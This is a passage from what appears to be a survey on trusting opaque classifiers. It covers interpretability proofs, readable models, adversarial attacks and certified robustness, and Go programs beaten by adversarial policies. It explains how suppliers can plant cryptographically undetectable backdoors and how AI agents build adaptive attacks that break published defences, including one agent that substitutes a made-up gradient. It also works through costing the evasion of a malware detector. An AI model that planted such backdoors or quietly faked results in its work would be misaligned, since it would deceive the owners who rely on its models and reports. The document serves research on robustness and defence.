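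The table shows the average guarantee from several of their 102 proof strategies, with the number of arithmetic operations each needs.

| What the proof uses | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it runs every input | 99.92% | 141 trillion |
| The network's division into three parts | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Most of the explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, without one trick for adding errors | 34.9% | 2 million |
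| The most simplified version of the network | 28.3% | 2 million |

If one of these networks is right on certain inputs containing at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more varied inputs made from the same numbers. This is why the program has far fewer cases to check in the second proof.

A guarantee depends on the quality of the proof as well as the quality of the explanation, so the drop to 70.2% does not mean that nobody understands the other 30 points of accuracy. The third and fourth proofs use much the same knowledge of the same networks, yet one guarantee is twice the other. Suppose two parts of a network contribute 0 and 10 on some inputs, and 10 and 0 on the rest. Their sum is always 10, but a proof that takes the worst case of each part separately can guarantee only 0. The trick recovers some of this loss.

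Depth makes this worse. If each layer can double the error it receives and the explanation of each layer adds an error of 0.01, the worst-case error after ten layers is 0.01 × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 10. The errors in a real network may mostly cancel, but a proof that relies on this must include a reason for it. Gross and colleagues call this build-up of error the main obstacle to their approach, and suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why the errors cancel.

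Proofs can still expose a bad explanation. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that combine two reorderings of five objects into one. Other researchers had already published an explanation of these networks, supported by experiments that altered the networks' internal activity. When Wu and colleagues turned that explanation into a proof, it guaranteed 0% accuracy for all 100 networks they had trained. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time it took to check every input. For roughly half of the networks it guaranteed nothing, and many of these worked differently from the explanation. Wu and colleagues also repeated the earlier experiments on a network that the published explanation could not fit and got similar results, so that test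 had been too easy to pass.

Later work has extended the method, but not yet to anything like a commercial classifier. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) applied it to a type of layer that the first study left out. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) tried to avoid writing each proof by hand by using crosscoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but describe many layers at once. On a language model with 33 million weights, this approach gave a meaningful guarantee for individual layers but not for the whole model.

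The non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC) accepts a good estimate of a network's accuracy in place of a proof. It considers a network explained when someone can calculate its accuracy from its weights about as efficiently as by testing it. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes a ten-weight network that compares two numbers. A handful of operations on its weights gave an error rate of 1 in 13,000, which would take tens of thousands of trials to measure. ARC more or less understands a similar network with 32 weights, but not one with 432 weights that finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy.

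This approach could eventually help with rare failures. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports estimates that sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation of random testing. Some estimates were within 30% of the true probability for events 100 times too rare to measure by random testing with similar computation. So far this works only for untrained networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) conjectures that, given a record of how a network was trained, some method of this kind can estimate the network's behavior as well as any other method.

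Even a perfect guarantee of accuracy is an average over inputs. The 95.3% guarantee leaves almost 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs unproved, and an attacker can choose among them. Two recent projects address changed inputs more directly. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied readable networks trained to stand in for the layers of a language model. They found that minor changes to the input flipped the strongest features in these stand-ins, which changed the explanation a person would read. They then proved limits on how far a stand-in can depart from the original under such changes. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) similarly looks for explanations that provably hold across a range of inputs.

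### Do readable models have to be less accurate?

If readable models were just as accurate as opaque ones, an owner could avoid the problem by using one. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that they often are, and that nobody should explain an opaque model after the fact when a readable one would do.

Rudin's best-known example is a replacement for COMPAS. A program called CORELS learned a list of three rules from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. The rules predict a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. They predict no arrest for everyone else. On that data, they are about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain a mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared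 with about 3% of forms with three entries.

COMPAS is a weak comparison, though, because experts designed it by hand and, according to Rudin, it is opaque only because its owner keeps it secret. Her other evidence is more relevant to machine learning. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, different methods performed within 1% of one another, and the larger gains came from understanding the results and correcting the data. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, readable models did as well as opaque ones.

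Rudin's theoretical argument starts from the fact that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well. If this set of good models is large and varied, it probably contains a simple one, so the owner can choose a model that people understand. D'Amour and colleagues instead see a danger in having many good models, because models with similar scores can fail differently.

Finding that model can take a lot of computation. CORELS searches for the list that minimizes

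(share of training examples misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it corrects at least 1% of the examples. This keeps the list short, but a group that makes up less than 1% of the data can never get its own rule. A short list can therefore be inaccurate on some slices of the data too, although its owner is more likely to notice which groups have no rule.

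Rudin's claim is strongest for tables of meaningful measurements. It may also hold there because re-arrest and loan default are hard to predict, which leaves opaque models little room to be more accurate. Pictures are different because a single pixel means nothing by itself. For these, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head of a particular sparrow. She reports that these networks are about as accurate as the opaque ones they are based on. But a deep network still determines what counts as similar, and *Birds look like cars* (2025) found that people can manipulate the comparison pictures in a network of this type.

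Concept bottleneck models give named features a larger role, but their accuracy doesn't always depend on what the names mean. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced the concepts in one common design with random strings of letters, and separately with terms from Roman law. The models still got more than 85% accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet. If x is the network's description of a picture, the design calculates concept scores W₁x and then class scores W₂(W₁x). This equals (W₂W₁)x, a single linear classifier, so training can reach nearly the same result whatever the concept scores are named. Adding a nonlinear step between the two calculations made the choice of concepts matter again.

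Another check is to replace a model's concept estimates with the correct values, which should improve its accuracy. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that this raised the accuracy of three designs but sharply lowered that of a fourth, called label-free. Tapli and colleagues use the label-free design as their example of the algebra problem, so two different tests suggest that its concept scores don't measure the concepts they are named after. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines this leakage as any accuracy above the best a classifier could achieve from the true concepts.

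*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes rounding each score to yes or no as one way of imposing a real bottleneck. Rounding barely reduced the leak on the birds. With the simplified labels, a classifier could still name the species from the rounded scores about 69% of the time, because the combination of 112 yes-or-no answers can identify a species.

*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) is the most encouraging recent result for Rudin's side. The method starts with an opaque classifier and a large set of unnamed features from a sparse autoencoder, then repeatedly adds the feature that best explains where the readable version still disagrees with the opaque one. On six image datasets and two text datasets, the readable version stayed close to the opaque model's accuracy with far fewer features than similar methods use. A person can check a few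 dozen feature names, though not thousands. However, only the last step is readable, because the features come from a large network that nobody can read. Stammer and colleagues also warn that a well-named feature may still follow a false clue.

Making a classifier's final step readable now reduces accuracy only slightly on many image tasks. For most of these tasks, researchers still can't make the whole classifier readable, from pixels to answer, without losing accuracy.

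### Attackers can fool readable models too

A bank's rule that flags transfers over $10,000 is easy to read, and a thief who knows it can send $9,999. People can see where a readable classifier's boundary is, but readability doesn't improve the boundary. Goodfellow and colleagues' attack fooled even a linear classifier with only one weight per pixel.

Attackers may not need to inspect the model they target. Inputs crafted to fool one type of model can also fool another, according to Communications of the ACM, and this holds among neural networks, logistic regression, support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbor methods. Replacing a neural network with a decision tree trained on the same data may therefore preserve some of the network's weaknesses.

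Concept bottlenecks also give attackers a new target, the concept scores, so named concepts are not a defence in themselves. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) found standard versions highly vulnerable to attacks on these scores, though a change to the training made them much more stable with little loss of accuracy. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) compared a concept bottleneck with an ordinary classifier on generated pictures of birds. The bottleneck was better at resisting attacks on a picture's geometry but worse at resisting attacks on the concepts.

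### A price list for attacks

A small, readable model does let a defender work out what an attacker could change and how much effort that would take. Rudin describes programs that learn scoring systems, in which each feature adds or subtracts a few points. As an invented example, suppose a malware detector of this kind flags any file with 4 or more points.

| Feature | Points | Attacker's cost to remove it |
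|---|---|---|
| Reads saved passwords | 3 | Impossible, since this is the file's purpose |
| Hides its code by compressing it | 2 | An afternoon's work |
| Has no trusted signature | 2 | $300 for a certificate |
| Contacts a week-old web address | 1 | $20 for an older address |

A file with all four features has 8 points. To get below 4, the attacker has to remove the last three, which costs $320 and takes an afternoon. The owner can work this out before anyone attacks, and can see what each repair would do. Giving the first feature 4 points would block this method, but it would also flag every browser and password manager. With an opaque model, an attack shows the owner only the cheapest method it happened to find, and a cheaper one may exist.

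The owner doesn't always need to read the whole model. Rudin counts a rule such as "this feature can only raise the score" as a mild form of interpretability, and Microsoft's monotonic classifiers follow this rule.

Some people argue that models should be kept secret because published ones are easy to game. Rudin replies that a model people can game was probably badly designed, because improving a credit score should require becoming a better borrower. In security, this means using features that an attacker can change only by making the file less harmful. Such features are hard to find, and harmless programs often share them, as the password example shows.

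Predicting attacks from a classifier's list of features and points also assumes that the attacker has to change the feature itself. This is reasonable when ordinary software measures the feature, for example by checking whether a file has a valid signature. If a neural network estimates the feature, the attacker may be able to change only the estimate. A bird classifier might give 3 points for a curved beak, but an attacker could remove those points by altering pixels elsewhere in the picture.

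## What can attack tests and proofs establish?

An owner who can't tell how a classifier makes its decisions can still attack it, or try to prove that no attack of a certain kind will work. Both methods estimate the classifier's true robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs it classifies correctly no matter how an attacker changes them, within a limit the owner sets on the size of the change.

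A successful attack settles the matter for one input. A failed attack doesn't, because a better one might succeed, so the share of inputs that survive an attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. A proof gives a lower bound, because the input may be safe even when the proof fails:

share proved safe ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ share that survived the attack.

RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers designed to resist attack, lists both proven and tested accuracy under attack for one small network from 2020. The attacker could change each color value in a CIFAR-10 picture by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The network's designers proved that it classifies 32.24% of the pictures correctly under any such change, and it classified 32.64% correctly when attacked. The test set has 10,000 pictures, so only 40 remain in doubt. But the network classifies just 44.73% of unaltered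 pictures correctly. The top-ranked model classifies 93.68% of unaltered pictures correctly and 73.71% under attack, but RobustBench lists no proof for it, so the only certain lower bound on its accuracy under attack is zero.

### Defences that hid the gradient

Many defences looked strong until somebody designed an attack specifically for them, known as an adaptive attack. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Athalye and colleagues broke eight in one 2018 paper, and Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen in 2020.

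The most common reason for a mistaken claim is that the defence hides the gradient without removing the errors. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest 0.1 before classification. Moving a pixel from 0.52 to 0.53 then has no effect, so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack has no direction to follow. But moving it to 0.56 changes the rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6, so larger changes can still cause errors. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when calculating the gradient, and will often find a direction that works.

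A defended network's measured accuracy can fall a long way under a stronger attack. The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the strongest activity in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero, which makes the network's scores change abruptly. One network with this defence had 18.50% accuracy under RobustBench's standard attack and 7.40% under a more persistent attack. A different network with the same defence had 0.16% accuracy under an adaptive attack.

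Tramèr and colleagues found that researchers often tested their own defences with adaptive attacks but missed stronger ones. Researchers can't easily tell when they have searched enough, and they have little reason to continue once their attacks fail.

### A standard attack and its limits

AutoAttack, which RobustBench uses, is a set of four attacks with no settings to tune. A picture counts as robust only if the classifier still labels it correctly under all four. One of them, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients, so it can succeed against a defence that merely hides them. Using several attacks also helps against defences that don't hide gradients. In a demonstration on 50 CIFAR-10 pictures, a simple gradient attack cut one network's accuracy to 58%, while two of AutoAttack's four attacks cut it to 52%.

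Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, who created RobustBench, restrict which defences can enter the benchmark. A classifier must have usable gradients, always give the same answer for the same input and not run an optimization procedure on each input. Defences that break these rules often just make gradient attacks harder, though the team makes an exception for those with provable guarantees. They argue that a standard attack mostly gives an accurate estimate of robustness for defences that follow the rules. They also invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks, and rank each model by its lowest known accuracy under attack.

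Those submissions have mattered. The table shows three cases in which researchers modified an existing robust model to improve it.

| Modification | Original model | Modified model, AutoAttack | Modified model, strongest known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable neural ODE | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, first model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, second model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |

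Each modification seemed to help under AutoAttack, but the gain disappeared under a stronger attack. In the first case, the stronger attack included inputs crafted against the original model, which still fooled the modified one. The original models' figures are also upper bounds, so we can't be sure the modifications made the models less robust, but we no longer have evidence that they helped.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of 186 robust models, names the first MeanSparse model as the most robust on CIFAR-10, with 75.28%. RobustBench ranks it below the model it modifies. Someone who reads only the AutoAttack column would therefore choose a different model from someone who follows RobustBench's ranking.

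An attack can fail because the model is robust or because the attack got stuck, and the course of the attack may not show which. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of a gradient attack on small networks that classify pictures of clothing. The classifier's error grew in much the same way in two adversarially trained networks with very different robust accuracy. The number of steps before the first wrong answer separated them better, but counting those steps is close to measuring robust accuracy itself. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a testing program that checks for problems before the main attacks, partly by comparing attacks that use the gradient with attacks that don't. If the attacks without the gradient do better, the gradient is probably misleading.

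### The best measured figures

These are the top models in RobustBench's tables, with the largest change that the attacker could make to each color value.

| Pictures | Largest change | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Ordinary networks score 0% under the same attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the best score under attack rose from about 44% for a model published in 2018 to 73.71% for one published in 2024. That model still ranked first in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). Bunzel found no model newer than 2024 in RobustBench. Progress may have slowed, or researchers may have stopped submitting models. Out of every 100 pictures, even the best CIFAR-10 model misclassifies about 20 under attack that it otherwise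 gets right.

Robust models also make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Bunzel compared them with undefended models of exactly the same design. At the limits in the table, the robust models' accuracy on ordinary inputs was lower by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These estimates are rough because the undefended models' accuracy figures came from papers and public collections that used different training methods.

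### Can AI agents do the testing?

Designing an adaptive attack takes expert time, so most defences are probably never tested against a good one. Carlini and colleagues tested whether AI agents could design these attacks. From 612,495 papers, they selected 211 with distinct defences and published code. They got the defences from 46 of these papers to run, in 51 versions, and added 24 defences that Google had rewritten as teaching exercises. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 pictures, and succeeds if it cuts the classifier's accuracy by more than half.

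Their agent follows the four stages a human expert would. It gets the defence running, finds a way to calculate a gradient, tries a one-step attack to check that the gradient is useful, and then builds a multi-step attack. In the first version of the study, from March 2025, the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11.

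Many of these failures had nothing to do with security. None of the models tested broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the programming library TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that version didn't have. In another case, where a step blocked the gradient, an agent substituted a made-up gradient that was useless for finding errors.

In the final version, from July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, and that their strongest group of agents together broke 37%. The group broke 87% of the teaching exercises, so clean code makes a large difference. AI models have since become much better at long programming tasks, so current agents would probably break many more of the real defences.

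A defence that survives such an agent has passed a weak test. Suppose that 90% of new defences are breakable and the agent breaks 37% of all new defences. Among the survivors, (0.90 − 0.37) / (1 − 0.37), or about 84%, are still breakable. If the agent broke 80% of all new defences, half of the survivors would be breakable, so survival would be much stronger evidence that a defence works. A successful attack isn't always conclusive either, because the researchers may have tested a simplified version of the defence or run it with poor settings.

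Even in the first version, the attacks cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence. An owner can now afford to have an agent attack a classifier before every release, but an attacker with a copy of the model can afford the same attacks.

### Proof by voting

To prove that an ordinary network is safe, a program has to follow every allowed change through every layer. Suppose each color value can change by up to 0.03. The output of a first-layer neuron with 27 inputs and weights of average size 0.1 can then change by at most 27 × 0.1 × 0.03, or about 0.08. The program calculates each layer's ranges from those of the layer before. These ranges tend to become much wider than the neurons' outputs can actually vary, as the worst-case errors did in the compact proofs. Exact methods avoid this, but in 2019 they could handle only networks of moderate size.

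Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid analysing the network at all. They build a new classifier that takes a vote over noisy copies of the input:

1. Add random noise with standard deviation σ to 100 copies of a picture, classify them all, and note the most common answer.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get that answer.
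3. From the count, calculate a cautious estimate, p, of the share of all possible noisy copies that would get it. The true share has at most a 0.1% chance of being below p.
4. If p is above one half, return the answer with a certified radius of R = σ Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, give no answer.

No change to the picture shorter than the certified radius can alter the outcome of the vote over all possible noisy copies. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every value. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16.

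The proof works by finding the worst classifier that could have produced the same vote. Changing the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and some copies may cross into the region of another class. Cohen and colleagues proved that the shift does most damage if the boundary is flat and directly in its path. A shift of length s then reduces the winning share from p to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ).

In the example, a shift of 0.5 leaves the original answer with at least 91% of the votes, and a shift of 1 leaves it with at least 63%. Its share can't fall to half until the shift reaches 1.16. The flat-boundary formula gives a guarantee here because the vote itself determines the answer, whereas for an ordinary classifier it only estimated the distance to the nearest error. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from the vote alone.

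The simple formula assumes that every other vote goes to a single rival class. If q is an upper limit on the runner-up's share, the radius is

R = (σ/2) × [ Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q) ].

With σ = 0.5, p = 0.8 and q = 0.05, this gives 0.62, compared with 0.42 from the simple formula.

### How large are the guarantees?

A radius of 1.16 is small for a picture with 150,528 color values. If an attacker spreads the change evenly, each value can change by 1.16 / √150,528, or about 0.003, which is about three-quarters of one brightness level on the scale from 0 to 255. The attacker could instead change a few pixels by more. According to Cohen and colleagues, a radius of 1 is enough to change 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8.

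The table gives some of their ImageNet results, based on a sample of 500 pictures. For each radius, the researchers chose the noise level that worked best.

| Radius | Right, with a guarantee to this radius | Right on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise makes larger guarantees possible but hides details the classifier needs. Later methods have improved on these 2019 figures. The 2019 figures aren't directly comparable with RobustBench's 59.68% for ImageNet, because changing every color value by 4 levels produces a change of length 6.1, well outside all three radii.

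Large guarantees also require a lot of computation. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, a few untested copies might not, so the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ. Certifying one ImageNet picture took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. Using 100 copies to get an answer without a radius took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier then declined to answer for 12% of pictures. An attacker can make it decline much more often by altering pictures to bring the vote closer to a tie, so anyone using this method in a security filter also has to decide what happens to inputs that get no answer.

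### What a guarantee covers

A guarantee covers only the changes in its threat model. Turning a picture by a few degrees or adding a handwritten note that reads "iPod" can change many pixels by large amounts, so either change can fall outside a small certified radius. Robust accuracy measured by attack has the same limitation. In a RobustBench demonstration on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog, an undefended network classified 74.4% correctly, while three networks trained to resist small changes classified 22.0% to 38.8% correctly. Croce and colleagues note that such training does help on average across many types of image damage, so fog is an unfavourable case.

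A guarantee is more useful when its threat model matches what attackers do. For example, the guarantee for Microsoft's monotonic malware classifiers covers attackers who add any number of features to a file.

A certified radius also doesn't show that the original answer was right. If 99% of the noisy copies of a cat picture are classified as dogs, the method certifies "dog" with the same radius of 1.16. The 49% in the table counts only correct answers, which the researchers could identify because they had the correct labels. In use, the owner sees only an answer and a radius, and the answer may be wrong even if it is stable.

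### Flaws that someone has hidden

An attack test can also miss a flaw that someone designed to evade it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* describes two ways a dishonest supplier could build in such a flaw, both of which depend on standard cryptographic assumptions.

The first works with any model and uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The supplier adds a hidden check to the model. If part of an input contains a valid signature for the rest, the model gives whatever answer the supplier wants. Otherwise, it behaves normally. A tester who only submits inputs and looks at the answers would have to forge a signature to trigger the flaw. If that is as hard as guessing a 128-bit number, a tester who tried a billion inputs a second for a century would have about a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of success.

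Someone who could read the model's code might notice the check. The second method hides the flaw even from someone who has the weights, though only in simple models. The supplier can use the agreed training program and data, and tamper only with the program's random numbers.

A clean result from an efficient test therefore can't rule out a planted flaw, however many attacks the owner tries. The voting method's proof holds for any network that classifies the noisy copies, so an owner who applies the method to a supplier's model gets a valid guarantee even if the model contains a hidden flaw. The guarantee covers only triggers smaller than the certified radius. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Goldwasser and others on another way to remove planted flaws without detecting them first.

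These results don't show that accidental flaws are undetectable, because the proof depends on someone choosing a secret and building the flaw around it. Shortcuts and non-robust features involve no such secret. Ordinary gradient attacks easily find accidental flaws in undefended networks. They can miss some in defended networks, but the reason may simply be a hidden gradient or an agent that can't run old code.

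## Does repairing known failures protect against unknown ones?

Owners usually repair a known failure by adding examples of it to the training data and retraining the classifier, which then normally gets those examples right. An attacker will look for failures the owner didn't add, so the value of a repair depends on how much it also reduces those other failures.

### Training on attacks

Adversarial training makes this kind of repair part of the training itself. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimize the average loss ℓ on inputs x with correct classes y. Adversarial training instead minimizes the loss that remains after an attack:

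min over θ of E[ max over δ of ℓ(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where δ is any change that the threat model allows. The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the most damaging change, and the outer minimum is the owner's search for weights that limit the damage. One round works like this:

1. Take a batch of training inputs and attack the current classifier with them, usually by following the gradient for several small steps.
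2. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the altered inputs, keeping the correct labels.
3. Attack the adjusted classifier with a new batch, since changes that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones.

A ten-step attack needs ten gradient calculations, and adjusting the weights needs one more, so this training takes about 11 times as much computing as usual. Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the owner trains against whatever changes the attack finds.

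Adversarial training can lower ordinary accuracy by making a classifier give up useful features. In a made-up example, modelled on one that Tsipras and colleagues published in 2019, each input has one strong value, +1 or −1, that matches the class 90% of the time. It also has 10,000 weak values, each of which leans toward the right class by 0.03 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The sum of the weak values leans toward the right class by 300 on average, with a standard deviation of 100, so a classifier that uses the sum is right 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can shift every value by 0.06 can change that average to −300, which cuts accuracy to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong value is right 90% of the time with or without the attack. Adversarial training favors this second classifier, which is about 10 points less accurate on ordinary inputs but about 90 points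 more accurate under attack.

The loss is also substantial in practice. Bunzel's comparison put it at 8 to 14 points on average, depending on the pictures.

### Other kinds of change

The same example shows how a repair can make a classifier weaker against a different attack. Suppose the attacker may change only one value, but by as much as 2. That is enough to flip the strong value, so the repaired classifier gets every input wrong. The unrepaired one is barely affected, because its total moves from about 300 to 298.

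Real classifiers are less extreme, but protection does sometimes fail to carry over, as it did for the networks in RobustBench's fog demonstration.

Protection carries over better when only the attacker's search method changes. RobustBench's leading models keep much of their accuracy under all four of AutoAttack's attacks, which respect the same limit on the size of the change. Training against a weak attack can still leave gaps. *Position* (2025), a paper on why certified defences don't yet make models secure, describes how training against one-step attacks led researchers to develop attacks with many steps. It argues that defences typically counter a particular attack and don't resist others. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) tested trained networks with between 10 and 500 attack steps, and the accuracy of two earlier training methods fell sharply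 as the steps increased. The paper's own method held up better, but the extra steps only extended the search for the same kind of change, so the result is little evidence of protection against other kinds.

### A bad player that beats a superhuman program

The most thorough test of whether repairs protect against new failures comes from Go, a board game in which players place stones on a grid to surround territory and capture enemy groups by enclosing them. Go programs choose moves, but they rely on a neural network that estimates who will win from a given position, a task close to classification.

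KataGo, the strongest Go program with public code, learned mostly by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates each side's chance of winning, and a search then tries out possible continuations. Researchers measure search in visits, and KataGo plays better than any human with as few as 64 per move.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could submit any position to KataGo's network and see its output, but had no access to the weights. Their first attack caused KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early and lose on points. They blocked it with a rule that stops KataGo from passing until passing can't affect the result, and the attack then lost all 1,000 test games. When they repeated the training against the patched program, they got a completely different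 attack that exploited another weakness.

The new attacker builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's stones then form a ring, which the attacker surrounds and captures. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. The attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, where a single move takes over an hour on good home hardware.

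The attacker loses to amateur Go players, and its training used only 14% as much computing as KataGo's. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from its games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without a computer's help. A person could understand and exploit this weakness in an opaque network, yet as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had done so in the years that players had been using KataGo.

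### Three repairs

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against it at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further against the repaired program, and the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits using a slightly different ring.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested this repair after more training, along with two others. They expected Go to be a favorable case because the program is very strong, an attacker can make only legal moves, and the ring weakness is easy to explain to a beginner. They trained new attackers against each repair.

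| Repaired program | New attack | Program's visits | Attacker's wins | Attacker's computing, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on hand-made positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Trained on more positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Ring, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
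| New network design | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

**Training on hand-made positions** stopped the original attack but left KataGo vulnerable to a new one, the gift attack. KataGo gives away two stones where a player could normally capture one back. Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier position, and the attacker arranges the board so that this rule blocks the recapture, which saves a group of the attacker's stones that seemed lost. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives the forbidden moves as input. The repair probably didn't create this weakness, because KataGo's developer found that older networks misjudge the same positions.

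The developer added positions from the gift attack and a newer ring attack to the training data. By May 2024, the gift attack won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the ring attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring attacker, shown in the second row of the table.

The researchers applied adversarial training more fully in **nine rounds of attack and repair**. In each round, they trained the program on games against the latest attacker (18%) and against itself (the rest), then trained a new attacker against the updated program. The program quickly learned to beat each attacker more than 95% of the time at 256 visits, and the final version could beat all eight earlier attackers. The ninth attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

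Every attacker in the series used a ring, though the rings differed in size, position, and the shape of the group inside. A person who could defend against one could defend against all, but the program had to learn the variations more or less separately.

KataGo's developer had suggested that its convolutional network, in which each layer mostly combines information from neighboring points, might judge groups by local patterns that fail on a large ring. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It played at a professional level but lost 2.5% of games to the original attacker, which had never trained against it, and 78% to a version with further training. The last figure in the table looks high because the program had little training and the figure includes the computing used for the original attack. Adapting the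 attack took about 73% as much computing as training the program.

### Do we know the cause now?

Given the transformer result, the use of a convolutional network is probably not the only cause, though Tseng and colleagues note that a much deeper transformer might do better. They suspect that self-play training is the cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore certain positions.

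Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) provide evidence that complicates both explanations in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. They trained two networks, one convolutional and one that alternated between convolutional and transformer layers, on a million games between strong human players, so neither learned through self-play. Each network then played the original attacker 30 times from each of 24 positions that already contained a ring. The convolutional network lost 70.44% of its games and the mixed one lost 23.91%.

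The convolutional network's losses suggest that self-play isn't necessary for the weakness. Rings are presumably rare in strong human games too, so a shortage of examples could explain both cases. The mixed network's better result suggests that design matters, although switching to a transformer alone wasn't enough. But Ju and colleagues didn't train a new attacker against the mixed network. KataGo also looked safe against the original attacker after its first repair, so the mixed network's result isn't yet evidence that it would resist new attackers.

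KataGo's developer, David Wu, gives a more specific explanation in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A group of stones is safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, that the opponent can't fill. As a rule of thumb, players check the four corners around an empty point to see whether it is a false eye, which the opponent can eventually destroy. The rule works for ordinary groups but can fail for a group that loops back on itself. Wu thinks the network has learned patterns like this one, which are right nearly everywhere but wrong for looped groups.

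This is plausible, but nobody has confirmed that the network uses such a rule. In the forum discussion *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu, who posts as lightvector, wrote that Go programs make the same mistaken generalization about which groups survive. RobertJasiek asked how anyone could know this without reverse-engineering the networks, and called it "guessed interpretation".

Wang and colleagues had taken a first step toward checking by comparing KataGo's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed the ring in one of them. The activity was similar up to layer 25, but in layer 26 it differed strongly in a few places. Training on ring positions changed the activity in much the same places. This suggests where in the network the weakness lies, but not what the network calculates there.

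### What a patch covers without a known cause

If the owner can't say what a network has learned wrongly, the main way to judge a patch is to test it on examples. Suppose ring positions vary in six ways, such as the size of the ring or the safety of the group inside, with three possibilities for each, which makes 3⁶, or 729, kinds of ring. If each round of repair trains the network on one kind and also fixes every kind that differs from it in only one way, the round covers 13 kinds. Nine rounds then cover at most 117 of the 729, or 16%, and the attacker needs only one of the rest. A repair that taught the network the general idea would cover all 729.

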